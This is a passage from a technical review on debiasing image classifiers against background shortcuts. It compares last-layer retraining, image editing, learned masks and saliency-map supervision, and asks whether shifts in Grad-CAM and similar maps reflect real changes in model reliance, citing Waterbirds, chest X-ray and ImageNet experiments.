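Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could distinguish the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

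Grad-CAM's formula shows what this does to the map. A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over all $Z$ positions, and the last layer multiplies each average by a weight $w_k^c$ and adds up the results. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c / Z$ at every position of feature map $k$, and Grad-CAM reduces to

$$L^c = \frac{1}{Z}\, \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Retraining the last layer changes the weights $w_k^c$ and leaves every feature map $A^k$ as it was. Suppose a mallard is on a lake and the network has two feature maps with two positions each, one over the bird and one over the water. The first feature map is 4 over the bird and 0 over the water. The second is 0 over the bird and 6 over the water. Leaving out the constant factor $1/Z$, the "waterbird" map looks like this:

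| | Weight of bird feature | Weight of water feature | Relevance on bird | Relevance on water | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| After | 3 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The object share has more than tripled, which reflects a real change in what the network relies on. Before retraining, replacing the lake with something that doesn't activate the water feature lowers the logit by 6, from 8 to 2. Afterwards, the same replacement lowers it by only 1.5, from 7.5 to 6. Retraining did not teach the network to detect the bird, however, because the network detects exactly the same things in the picture as before.

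The map also becomes misleading if the features are not cleanly separated. Suppose that the bird feature partly responds to the water around the bird, so that its activation drops from 4 to 2 when the lake is removed. Removing the lake then lowers the logit by 7 before retraining and by 4.5 afterwards. Retraining has therefore reduced the model's reliance on the lake by 36%, but the relevance on the water still falls by 75%, as it does when the features are cleanly separated.

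In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) retrained the last layer of a skin cancer classifier. Nearly half of the benign training pictures showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of units that responded mainly to the patch. But it kept some mixed units, which highlighted the lesion when there was no patch and the patch when there was one. The paper shows three pairs of maps from before and after retraining. In one pair, the highlighting moves from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion is highlighted more strongly after retraining, but some of the patch is still highlighted.

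The accuracies also suggest that the patch still affected the model's predictions. After retraining, the model recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch and 85.8% of those without one. Le and colleagues had pasted the patches onto the malignant pictures for both retraining and testing, so the new layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches.

Last-layer retraining depends on balanced data to work well. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that it didn't improve on ordinary training when the data for the new layer had the same group balance as the original training set. When Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reran the method on Waterbirds in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, it reached 90.7% worst-group accuracy with all four groups available. Without the mismatched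 groups, it reached 15.1%, while ordinary training reached 33.4%.

### Changing the training pictures

Another approach edits the training pictures so that the background stops predicting the label. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, did this in two ways. In the first, they kept the object and its label and altered the background, for instance by replacing it with noise. In the second, they removed the object, filled the hole with a generative network, and trained the classifier to give the resulting picture $\tilde{x}$ a low probability of the original class $y$, by adding the loss

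$$-\log\big(1 - P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

They then scored the models' maps by how well a pixel's relevance predicted whether it belonged to the object. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every object pixel has more relevance than every background pixel. These are the results for Waterbirds test pictures with mismatched backgrounds:

| Training | Accuracy | Location score |
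|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 48.8 |
| Background replaced with noise | 80.7% | 50.6 |
| Bird removed and hole filled | 85.6% | 48.4 |

Removing the bird gave the larger gain in accuracy, 9.5 points, but the location score hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the maps would have concluded that the method had failed. The method did reduce accuracy on matching backgrounds, from 98.4% to 95.2%.

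On ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues also measured something close to reliance on the background by giving each object a background from the next class in a fixed order. With ordinary training, this raised the predicted probability of that next class by 10.1 percentage points. Removing objects from training pictures reduced the effect to 7.4 points, while the location score rose only from 58.2 to 58.7. Shuffling the background pixels instead raised the location score to 61.6 but reduced the effect only to 9.2 points. Shuffling therefore changed the maps more than removing objects did, but reduced the background's influence less. Chang and colleagues suggest that shuffling helped partly by teaching the network to recognise the objects better, which would increase the relevance on the object without removing the background's effect.

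Across all the trained models, including some with a penalty on background relevance, the location score explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy on the next-class pictures. It explained 8% on Waterbirds with mismatched backgrounds and 16% on wildlife-camera photographs from new places. These figures may be low partly because the score depends only on how the pixels rank by relevance. If every background pixel lost half its relevance but the ranking stayed the same, the score would not change.

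Editing has an advantage over last-layer retraining when the training data has no mismatched pictures. In Roder and Schweighofer's rerun, Chang and colleagues' method still reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy without those pictures, compared with 85.7% when all groups were available. But editing needs an object mask or box for each picture it changes. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small detector on 287 labelled pictures to find the birds, then pasted them onto other backgrounds. When mismatched pictures were missing, this approach scored 13.1 points higher than Chang and colleagues' method.

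### Masks that the network learns by itself

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) builds region selection into the network. At several layers, a small extra network decides for each position whether to keep the features there or set them to zero. It learns this from class labels, without object masks. For datasets with strong shortcuts, an extra loss term gradually reduces the proportion of positions kept to a target of 25% or 35%.

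They tested four variants on ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern convolutional network, and calculated the object share from Grad-CAM maps. "Deep" and "deeper" indicate how far back towards the early layers the masking extends, with "deep" reaching the earlier of the two:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds-95% | Object share | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds-100% | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
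| No masking | 81.6% | 68.3% | 39.6% | 57.2% |
| Deep, 25% kept | 91.2% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 60.1% |
| Deep, 35% kept | 90.7% | 63.0% | 77.1% | 57.2% |
| Deeper, 25% kept | 92.7% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Deeper, 35% kept | 92.3% | 71.7% | 78.1% | 68.5% |

Accuracy rose in every case, and the object share usually rose too. But the "deep, 35%" variant gained 9.1 points of accuracy on Waterbirds-95% while its object share fell by 5.3 points. On Waterbirds-100%, it gained 37.5 points of accuracy with no change in object share. The paper's text gives an improvement in object share of about 30% for Waterbirds-100%, but the largest improvement in these results is 11.3 points.

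The first row shows that more than two-thirds of the relevance on Waterbirds-95% was already on the bird without any debiasing. This also supports Noohdani and colleagues' finding, using a different network and score.

Alshami and colleagues are only partly right that the masks show what causes the prediction. A position that the network keeps can carry information from the surrounding background, as deep activations generally do, and the choice of positions depends on a summary of the whole picture. If Grad-CAM uses the masked features, the discarded positions always get zero relevance, so a concentrated map is partly a product of the design. In a user study, participants preferred the new model's maps to the baseline's in 70.7% of cases, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

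### Selected pictures

Many claims about shifted maps are supported by only a few examples. There seems to be no count of how many debiasing papers show only a few, but such papers are easy to find. Waterbirds has 5,794 test pictures, so even if a baseline highlighted the background in only 5% of them, there would be about 290 suitable pictures to choose from.

Random selection avoids this problem. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) shows Grad-CAM maps for randomly selected Waterbirds test pictures and for some of the baseline's failures. The baseline's maps highlight the background, while the debiased model's maps highlight the bird. This is better evidence than hand-picked pictures, but one figure contains too few pictures to estimate how often the maps shift or by how much.

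Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, show example maps but report no location score. During training, their method, ETF-Debias, gives the classifier a ready-made signal for the shortcut, so that the network is less likely to learn the shortcut itself. At test time, they replace this signal with zeros. Accuracy improved, for example from 76.6% to 92.2% on pictures of dogs and cats in which 5% of the training examples broke the link between the animal and its colour. They conclude from a few class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, that the model's attention is "significantly rectified".

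Even a large, random set of maps could not have answered that question for the dogs and cats, because the shortcut was fur colour, which is part of the animal.

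## Training a model so that its relevance falls on the object

Unlike the debiasing methods described so far, map supervision makes the shift in the maps part of the training goal. Some or all of the training pictures come with a mask or a box that marks the object, and the network minimises a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$ grows when relevance falls outside the object, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$.

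Most of these maps contain gradients, so training has to differentiate the gradients again to find which weight changes would move the relevance. This is slow, so Rao and colleagues save time by supervising the map of only one randomly chosen class per picture. Training also can't use RISE or LIME, because their maps can't be differentiated in this way.

### What the penalties leave free

Researchers developed the main penalties between 2017 and 2023. The best known comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, or RRR, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017. Let $b_i$ be 1 for background pixels and 0 for object pixels, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The penalty is

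$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \sum_i \Big( b_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \Big)^2$$

With two classes, this equals $(1 - 2p)^2$ times the squared background gradient of the difference between the logits, where $p$ is the probability of either class. The factor is close to 1 when the network is confident, so the penalty still applies after the network has fitted the training pictures. When $p$ is near 1/2, the factor is close to 0 and the background gradient is barely penalised.

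RRR puts no pressure on how the network uses the object. It also considers only the gradient at each training picture, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the logit is

$$z = 2 \times \text{object} + 3 \times \min(\text{background},\, 1)$$

with object = 1 and background = 3. The logit is 5, and the background contributes 3 of it. But the background's effect has reached a plateau, so its gradient is zero. The RRR penalty is therefore zero too, and a gradient map gives the object 100% of the relevance, although removing the background would lower the logit from 5 to 2.

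GradMask, which Simpson, Dutil and colleagues published in 2019, penalises the background gradient of a single output $y_c$, the one for the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \Big\| b \odot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} \Big\|_2$$

GradMask has the same loophole. If $y_c$ is a logit, its penalty also leaves out the other logits, so on a picture of a mallard in a forest it doesn't penalise the model for using the trees to raise the landbird logit.

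Rao and colleagues' Energy loss is the object share with a minus sign. The loss doesn't depend on where inside the marked region the relevance falls, which helps when the region is a rough box. But it has the same weaknesses as the object share. The network can reduce the loss by raising the bird's relevance without reducing the forest's, and the loss doesn't include negative relevance on the forest.

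Rao and colleagues also tested two losses that reward a map for filling the box. The L1 loss pushes relevance towards an even level inside the box and zero outside. A cross-entropy loss rewards relevance inside the box but does not directly penalize relevance in the background.

### Scoring a map that was the training target

If researchers penalise a map during training and then score the same kind of map, a higher score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The before-and-after test is therefore much weaker for map supervision than for other debiasing methods.

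In Rao and colleagues' experiments on everyday photographs, the Energy loss gave the best object share for a given classification performance, while the L1 loss generally gave the best IoU, which is higher when the relevance fills the box. Each loss did best on the score most similar to it, so which loss looked better depended largely on the score used.

Scoring new pictures can show that the maps have changed in general, but not that the network has stopped using the background. The network with the plateau would get a perfect gradient map on any new picture with a strong background. A different attribution method could reveal that it still uses the background. Integrated Gradients, with a reference of zero, attributes 2 to the object and 3 to the background, so the object's share is 40% instead of 100%.

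Some of Rao and colleagues' results go slightly beyond the training target. In a B-cos network, supervising the maps at a middle layer improved the maps at the input almost as much as supervising the input maps directly. They also used object masks to check where relevance fell within the boxes. Training with the Energy loss put more of it on the object than training with the L1 loss did, even though the Energy loss does not distinguish the object from the background inside its box. However, both checks used the same attribution method as the training.

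### Fine-tuning vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues applied map supervision to large vision transformers that had already learned to classify ImageNet. They fine-tuned each model as follows:

1. Take three training pictures from each of 500 classes, 1,500 in all, with a mask for each object.
2. Compute the relevance map $R$ from the model's attention values and their gradients.
3. Calculate a background term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}$, the mean squared difference between the background's relevance and 0.
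4. Calculate a foreground term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}$, the mean squared difference between the object's relevance and 1, the highest possible value.
5. Calculate a confidence term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$, which falls as the model becomes more certain of the class it already predicts.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the total, and go through the pictures 50 times.

The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$$

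so the overall weights are 1.6 for the background, 0.24 for the foreground and 0.2 for confidence. Chefer and colleagues kept the foreground weight low partly because they found too much relevance on the background more often than too little on the object. The foreground term also asks for equal relevance on the whole object, which could stop the model from concentrating on a distinctive part.

The confidence term is there to preserve accuracy. It uses the model's own prediction instead of the correct label, so fine-tuning needs no labels.

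They tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary the background, rotation and viewpoint. These are the accuracies for ViT-B, a medium-sized model, including versions with one term left out:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| All three terms | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
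| No background term | 81.5% | 19.1% | 39.7% |
| No foreground term | 80.2% | 24.1% | 41.8% |
| No confidence term | 77.8% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| GradMask | 81.8% | 17.5% | 36.7% |
| RRR | 81.9% | 18.9% | 38.1% |

The gains extended to classes that were not used for fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B gained 8.1 points both on the fine-tuning classes and on the rest. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy did not fall on the fine-tuning classes, but it dropped from 81.0% to 78.6% on the others. Automatically generated masks worked nearly as well as human ones, with accuracy of 23.0% on ImageNet-A and 40.8% on ObjectNet.

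It is less clear how much of the gain comes from suppressing the background. Without the background term, ViT-B still gained 4.6 points instead of 7.1 on ObjectNet, and 3.1 instead of 8.1 on ImageNet-A. Removing the confidence term reduced the gains even more. In DeiT-B, another transformer, the background term mattered more and the confidence term much less. On sketches, which often have plain backgrounds, the average gain over seven models was only 0.9 points, compared with 5.8 on ImageNet-A. This fits the idea that the method works through the background, but sketches differ from photographs in many other ways.

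The comparison with RRR and GradMask is also weak evidence against those two methods. Their inventors used them throughout training, but Chefer and colleagues used them only during fine-tuning and had trouble getting the background penalty to converge.

The maps improved in all seven models. In ViT-B, mean IoU with the object masks rose from 58.3 to 65.8, and mean average precision, which depends on how the pixels rank by relevance, rose from 85.3 to 87.5. The larger gain in IoU is unsurprising because the foreground term rewards maps for covering the whole object, as IoU does.

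Chefer and colleagues probably scored these maps with the same method they had used in training. The paper describes the scored maps only as "the resulting relevance maps" and names no other method. According to the code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the test builds on code from an earlier paper about explaining transformers, which leaves some doubt about the exact method. But the earlier approach also combines attention with gradients, so it would hardly be an independent check. The rise from 58.3 to 65.8 is therefore weak evidence of what the model relies on, and the accuracies on new kinds of pictures are better evidence.

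Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on some classes in which the labelled object was not the most prominent in the image. Pool tables were among the worst affected classes in ImageNet-A. Chefer and colleagues looked at the first three pool-table images that the model classified correctly before fine-tuning but not afterwards. In two of them, the fine-tuned model correctly named an object in the foreground, and in the third it mistook a hat for a bucket.

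### Reversing the task

Rao and colleagues tested map supervision on Waterbirds-100%, where every bird in the training set is on its matching background. They provided bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training pictures, about 48 in total. This raised a B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss.

A 12.7-point gain in worst-group accuracy was reported, but this network did worse on another group, landbirds on water. Its accuracy on that group rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%, so the true worst-group gain was 3.2 points. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%.

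In the reversed task, the model had to identify the background, and training penalized relevance inside the bird's box. The Energy loss raised accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8% for waterbirds on land, and from 62.8% to 70.2% for landbirds on water.

The reversal is a useful control because map supervision might help for reasons unrelated to where it directs the relevance. For example, a penalty on gradients also makes a network smoother, which might improve its recognition of birds in general. That improvement would look like successful guidance in the normal task, but it would lower the score in the reversed task, where an answer that follows the bird is wrong whenever bird and background conflict. If accuracy rises in both tasks, the location of the mask must be making a difference.

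The effect is easier to see if one counts how often each network's answer follows the bird, whichever answer is officially correct. For the reversed task, this is 100% minus the reported accuracy. The figures below are for pictures with mismatched backgrounds and the Energy loss:

| Network and supervised map | Picture | No guidance | Guided to bird | Guided to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Waterbird on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 37.2% |
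| B-cos, input | Landbird on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, last layer | Waterbird on land | 53.7% | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, last layer | Landbird on water | 39.6% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, input | Waterbird on land | 53.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, input | Landbird on water | 39.6% | 42.4% | 49.3% |

With the same training pictures and labels, the B-cos network's results changed in opposite directions depending on which region the penalty covered, which is good evidence that the guidance steered the network. The ordinary ResNet-50 also responded well to guidance at its last layer, except that guiding it to the background had almost no effect on its results for landbirds on water.

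The guidance failed when applied at the input. On pictures of landbirds on water, the ordinary network followed the bird more often when guided to the background than when guided to the bird or not guided at all. Someone who had run only the normal task might have credited the guidance with the rise from 39.6% to 42.4%. Individual figures are uncertain because standard deviations between runs were as high as about 7 points. Rao and colleagues describe the input maps of ordinary networks as noisy and suggest that this makes them hard to optimise.

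### Guidance from a text description

Petryk and colleagues, who introduced the reversed task, replaced boxes with words. They gave CLIP the phrases "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird", and used Grad-CAM to find the parts of each training picture that matched. After averaging the two maps and scaling the result to values $A_i$ between 0 and 1, they trained a ResNet-50 with a variant of the RRR penalty:

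$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \sum_i \Big| (1 - A_i)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \Big|$$

The penalty doesn't apply to pixels that clearly match the phrase, and it is smaller for pixels whose match is uncertain. CLIP is needed only during training. It doesn't have to be good at the task itself, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% was only 43.5%.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.3% to 56.7% on Waterbirds-100%, and from 73.1% to 76.5% on the 95% version, where ordinary training already does much better.

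Petryk and colleagues partly avoided the circularity problem by training on gradients but scoring with RISE, which hides parts of the picture and uses no gradients. In the pointing game, the map's most relevant point fell on the bird in 59.3% of pictures for Waterbirds-100%, up from 46.5%, and in 69.4% for Waterbirds-95%, up from 60.0%. A network that had only learned to flatten its gradients over the background would have had no obvious reason to improve on this test.

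However, the pointing game score is unstable. Petryk and colleagues also trained a network without map supervision, giving more weight to the rarer class. On Waterbirds-100%, this weighting lowered the pointing score from 46.5% to 26.3%, while worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 34.8%. The class weighting was unrelated to the background, yet it changed the pointing score more than the guidance did.

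Their reversed task also supports the method. With phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", worst-group accuracy at naming the background rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. But this control is weaker than Rao and colleagues' version, because the ordinary baselines for the two tasks can't have been the same networks. The baseline for birds averaged 69.8% over the four groups. Even if it had classified every bird on a matching background correctly, it could have averaged at most 80.2% at naming backgrounds, yet the reported baseline for that task averaged 86.8%.

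The difference may come from the validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model. Petryk and colleagues' set contained mismatched pictures labelled for the task they were testing, so it showed whether the bird or the background was the right clue. Rao and colleagues removed the mismatched pictures from their set to avoid this.

Guidance from words also depends on CLIP locating the object. When CLIP's map missed the bird, the trained network tended to miss it too. Like all map supervision, the method works only if the shortcut and the object occupy different pixels.

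### Penalising a whole neighbourhood

More recent work tries to close the loophole in RRR. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient that the background can have anywhere near the training picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| b \odot \nabla_x f(x + b \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and $\xi$ is a change to the background of size at most $\varepsilon$. In the model with the plateau, the background has a value of 3, and lowering it to 1 does not change the output. The penalty is therefore still zero if $\varepsilon$ is less than 2, but with a larger $\varepsilon$ the search reaches the slope, where the gradient is 3.

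This connects the map to the model's behaviour more closely than RRR does. If the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ is $\delta$, no background change within that neighbourhood can alter the output by more than $\delta \varepsilon$. The guarantee only covers changes up to size $\varepsilon$, and replacing a forest with a lake is a much bigger change.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first samples random changes to the background and keeps the worst, the second searches for a bad change step by step, and the third calculates an upper bound. The first two can miss the true maximum. The upper bound can be far too high, and the researchers report results for it only on small networks.

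The paper's formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, whereas the main objective measures the gradient's size. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so a penalty on changes alone would be zero no matter how heavily the model relied on the background.

They tested the method on several datasets with known shortcuts. In one, a grey patch in the corner of each handwritten digit gave away the label during training. Others contained skin lesions with coloured patches and plants on a telltale background. On ImageNet photographs, they used a noise test much like Moayeri and colleagues' relative foreground sensitivity, in which a higher score means more sensitivity to the object relative to the background:

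| Training | Digits, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group | Plants, worst group | ImageNet noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 48.5 |
| RRR | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 51.6 |
| RRR with SmoothGrad | 85.3% | 64.6% | 61.9% | 53.4 |
| Neighbourhood, sampling | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% | 62.4 |
| Neighbourhood, search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 68.5 |
| Neighbourhood, upper bound | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% | – |

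At least one of the neighbourhood methods clearly beat RRR on every dataset, but which one did best varied. Some results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation for plants of 20.6 points for RRR and 29.2 for sampling. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of each image with SmoothGrad made little difference, which suggests that the worst gradient in the neighbourhood matters more than the typical one.

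Ghitu and colleagues also measured how much the gradients could vary within the neighbourhood. On the digits, the variation in the penalised region was 57% of that in the rest of the picture with RRR, and 2.4% with the upper-bound method. This comparison is circular in the same way as scoring a trained map, because the upper-bound method directly minimises almost the same quantity. The accuracies and the noise test are more informative because they measure the network's predictions.

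The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. The most damaging error was enlarging the region marked as irrelevant, because the penalty then covered part of the object. Rao and colleagues found that enlarging their boxes by up to 50% barely affected the Energy loss, but their boxes mark the permitted region, so enlarging them only leaves more background unpenalised. Masks don't help against shortcuts that nobody has marked, and Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another.

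They also report a surprising result about weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that RRR includes alongside its map penalty. When they kept weight decay at its tuned strength and removed more and more of the masks, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They suspect that weight decay, which contains no information about the object's location, caused much of the success of earlier methods or was at least necessary for it. To show that map supervision itself helped, an experiment therefore needs a comparison network with the same weight decay and no masks.

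## Whether a shift in the map goes with a change in behaviour

If attribution maps show what a model relies on, the debiasing methods that move the most relevance onto the object should also do best on pictures where the shortcut fails. Two studies compared several methods on both measures, and in each study the methods that improved the maps most were often not the ones that improved the predictions most.

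### One cross or two

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet in six ways on tasks with a planted shortcut. In the simplest task, the network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. Each training picture also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The test pictures had the corners swapped, so a network that relied on the box would get all of them wrong.

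The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a random picture of the positive class a higher score than a random picture of the other class. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the pair the wrong way round gives 0, which is what ordinary training got on this task.

Two of the other five methods, RRR and GradMask, penalise gradients outside a marked region. A third, masked training, scrambles the pixels outside that region in a new order each time and trains only on the scrambled pictures, but the test pictures are intact. Masked training served as a control because it uses the same masks as the other methods but doesn't constrain the network's maps or activations.

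ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, shows the network both versions of each picture and penalises any difference in its activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \big\| o(\tilde{x}) - o(x) \big\|_2, \qquad \tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \text{shuffle}(x)$$

Here $m$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and $o$ is the outputs of a layer near the end of the network. The penalty is zero if scrambling the background leaves these outputs unchanged. ActDiff never computes an attribution map, so training does not directly reward a shift in relevance. The last method is an adversarial version of the same idea, in which a second network is trained to predict from the activations whether the background is scrambled.

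On the crosses, networks trained with masked training or ActDiff learned the task, as did those trained with the adversarial method, though with more difficulty. Training with GradMask or RRR was unstable and never reached the best performance, but it did stop the network from relying on the box. Across all the trained networks, better saliency maps were associated with higher AUC.

Masked training was an exception. The box never appeared in the training pictures, and the networks classified the test pictures well, but their maps still assigned relevance to the box.

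### Two chest X-ray tasks

The other two tasks used real X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. The images came from two collections. One supplied 90% of the sick patients in the training set, and the other supplied 90% of those in the test set. The mask was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections looked different.

In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Boxes marked the signs of the disease. The training sets were small, with 5,542 images for the heart task and 2,696 for pneumonia.

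To score a map, Viviano and colleagues kept as many of its most relevant pixels as the mask contained and calculated the IoU of the two regions. These are averages over ten networks per method:

| Training | Heart: AUC | IoU, gradient | IoU, occlusion | Pneumonia: AUC | IoU, gradient | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
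| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On the heart task, masked training had the highest AUC, although its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps a great deal and the AUC a little. The AUCs of all three methods are too close to rank, given standard deviations of up to 0.09.

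On the pneumonia data, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, though its maps got slightly worse. GradMask had the best gradient maps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Its maps lost their advantage when they were made with occlusion instead, which suggests that GradMask mainly improved the kind of map it was trained on.

If the boxes covered 15% of the image, a map that highlighted pixels at random would have an IoU of about 0.08, so most of the pneumonia maps may be close to chance. AUC doesn't directly measure what the network relies on. GradMask's AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.49, which could mean that the network largely stopped using the direction of the X-ray but didn't learn to recognise pneumonia. In that case, its maps would have been accurate about the shortcut even though the network detected pneumonia no better than chance.

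Viviano and colleagues also trained networks on data without a planted correlation. None of the methods improved much on ordinary training, which had an AUC of 0.93 for the heart and 0.76 for pneumonia. GradMask raised the gradient IoU on the heart task from 0.48 to 0.55 but barely changed the AUC.

### What raised the pneumonia score

ActDiff's penalty probably did not cause its large gain. The 0.68 came from networks trained with $\lambda = 1.6$. When Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of values, they selected a $\lambda$ of about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was 0.71. They suspect that even a tiny penalty is powerful when the marked boxes are small. But at that strength, the activations would have to differ by about a trillion for the penalty to reach 1.

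The searches also gave each method a different learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The rate was about 240 times smaller for ActDiff with $\lambda = 1.6$ than for ordinary training. Smaller steps may account for part of the gain.

Another part probably came from the validation set, which had the same reversed correlation as the test set and so favoured settings and stopping points at which the network did not use the shortcut. In a rerun, the validation set had the same correlation as the training data, as it would after a random split of one collection. ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia was then 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. On the heart task, masked training (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still beat ordinary training (0.64).

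Whatever the cause, the AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.68 without relevance moving into the boxes, so comparing the maps from before and after would have missed the improvement.

### Why relevance stays outside the mask

Viviano and colleagues expected that a network trained to ignore everything outside the mask would have no relevance there. They attribute the relevance that remained to the convolutional network applying the same filters everywhere, so that a filter learned inside the mask also responds to similar patterns outside it. For example, a filter for the arms of a cross could respond to the edges of the box. Masked training does not prevent this, because the network first receives an intact background at test time.

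The shortcut may also be present inside the mask. An X-ray taken from behind differs from one taken from the front across the whole chest, including the area with signs of pneumonia, so restricting the network to that area doesn't remove the shortcut, and relevance there doesn't show that the network recognises the disease. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined".

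The boxes may also be too strict a standard. In the averaged maps, ActDiff appeared to move relevance towards the lungs, which is where a doctor would look, even though the IoU with the boxes fell.

Viviano and colleagues used one small architecture, small datasets and very strong shifts between training and test data. They say that other settings need testing before anyone concludes that maps and generalisation are unrelated.

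### Planting three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues separated the questions more carefully. They pasted pictures of clothing from ten classes onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, and reached similar overall conclusions with both.

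The four training methods follow the objectives that Ying, Hase and Bansal combined in *VisFIS* (2022), a method for training models that answer questions about pictures. Each adds a term to the usual loss:

- Object-only training also shows the network each object on a plain background of average colour and trains it to give the right class.
- Uncertainty training covers the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
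- Invariance penalises relevance outside the object mask.
- Alignment penalises differences between the map and the mask.

The first two use the mask to edit pictures. The last two are forms of map supervision and use the gradient map of the correct class. Because the map is scaled to add up to 1, the invariance penalty equals 1 minus the object share, calculated with absolute values.

Dembinsky and colleagues then took four separate measurements. For robustness, they used accuracy on pictures where the shortcut was random. For plausibility, they used mainly the object share, and for fidelity a deletion test. To measure reliance, they showed the models pictures with only the object or only the shortcut and calculated the foreground preference:

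$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

Suppose a model classifies 50% of the object-only pictures correctly and 90% of the shortcut-only pictures. Its foreground preference, the first accuracy minus the second, is −40 points. If debiasing changes these accuracies to 65% and 45%, the preference becomes +20. Both accuracies need to be reported too, because the preference could also rise from −40 to +20 if the model got worse on both kinds of picture. With ten classes, a model that could no longer use the shortcut at all would get 10% of the shortcut-only pictures right by guessing, so its preference would be +20 if its object-only accuracy had fallen from 50% to 30%.

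### Better maps or better predictions

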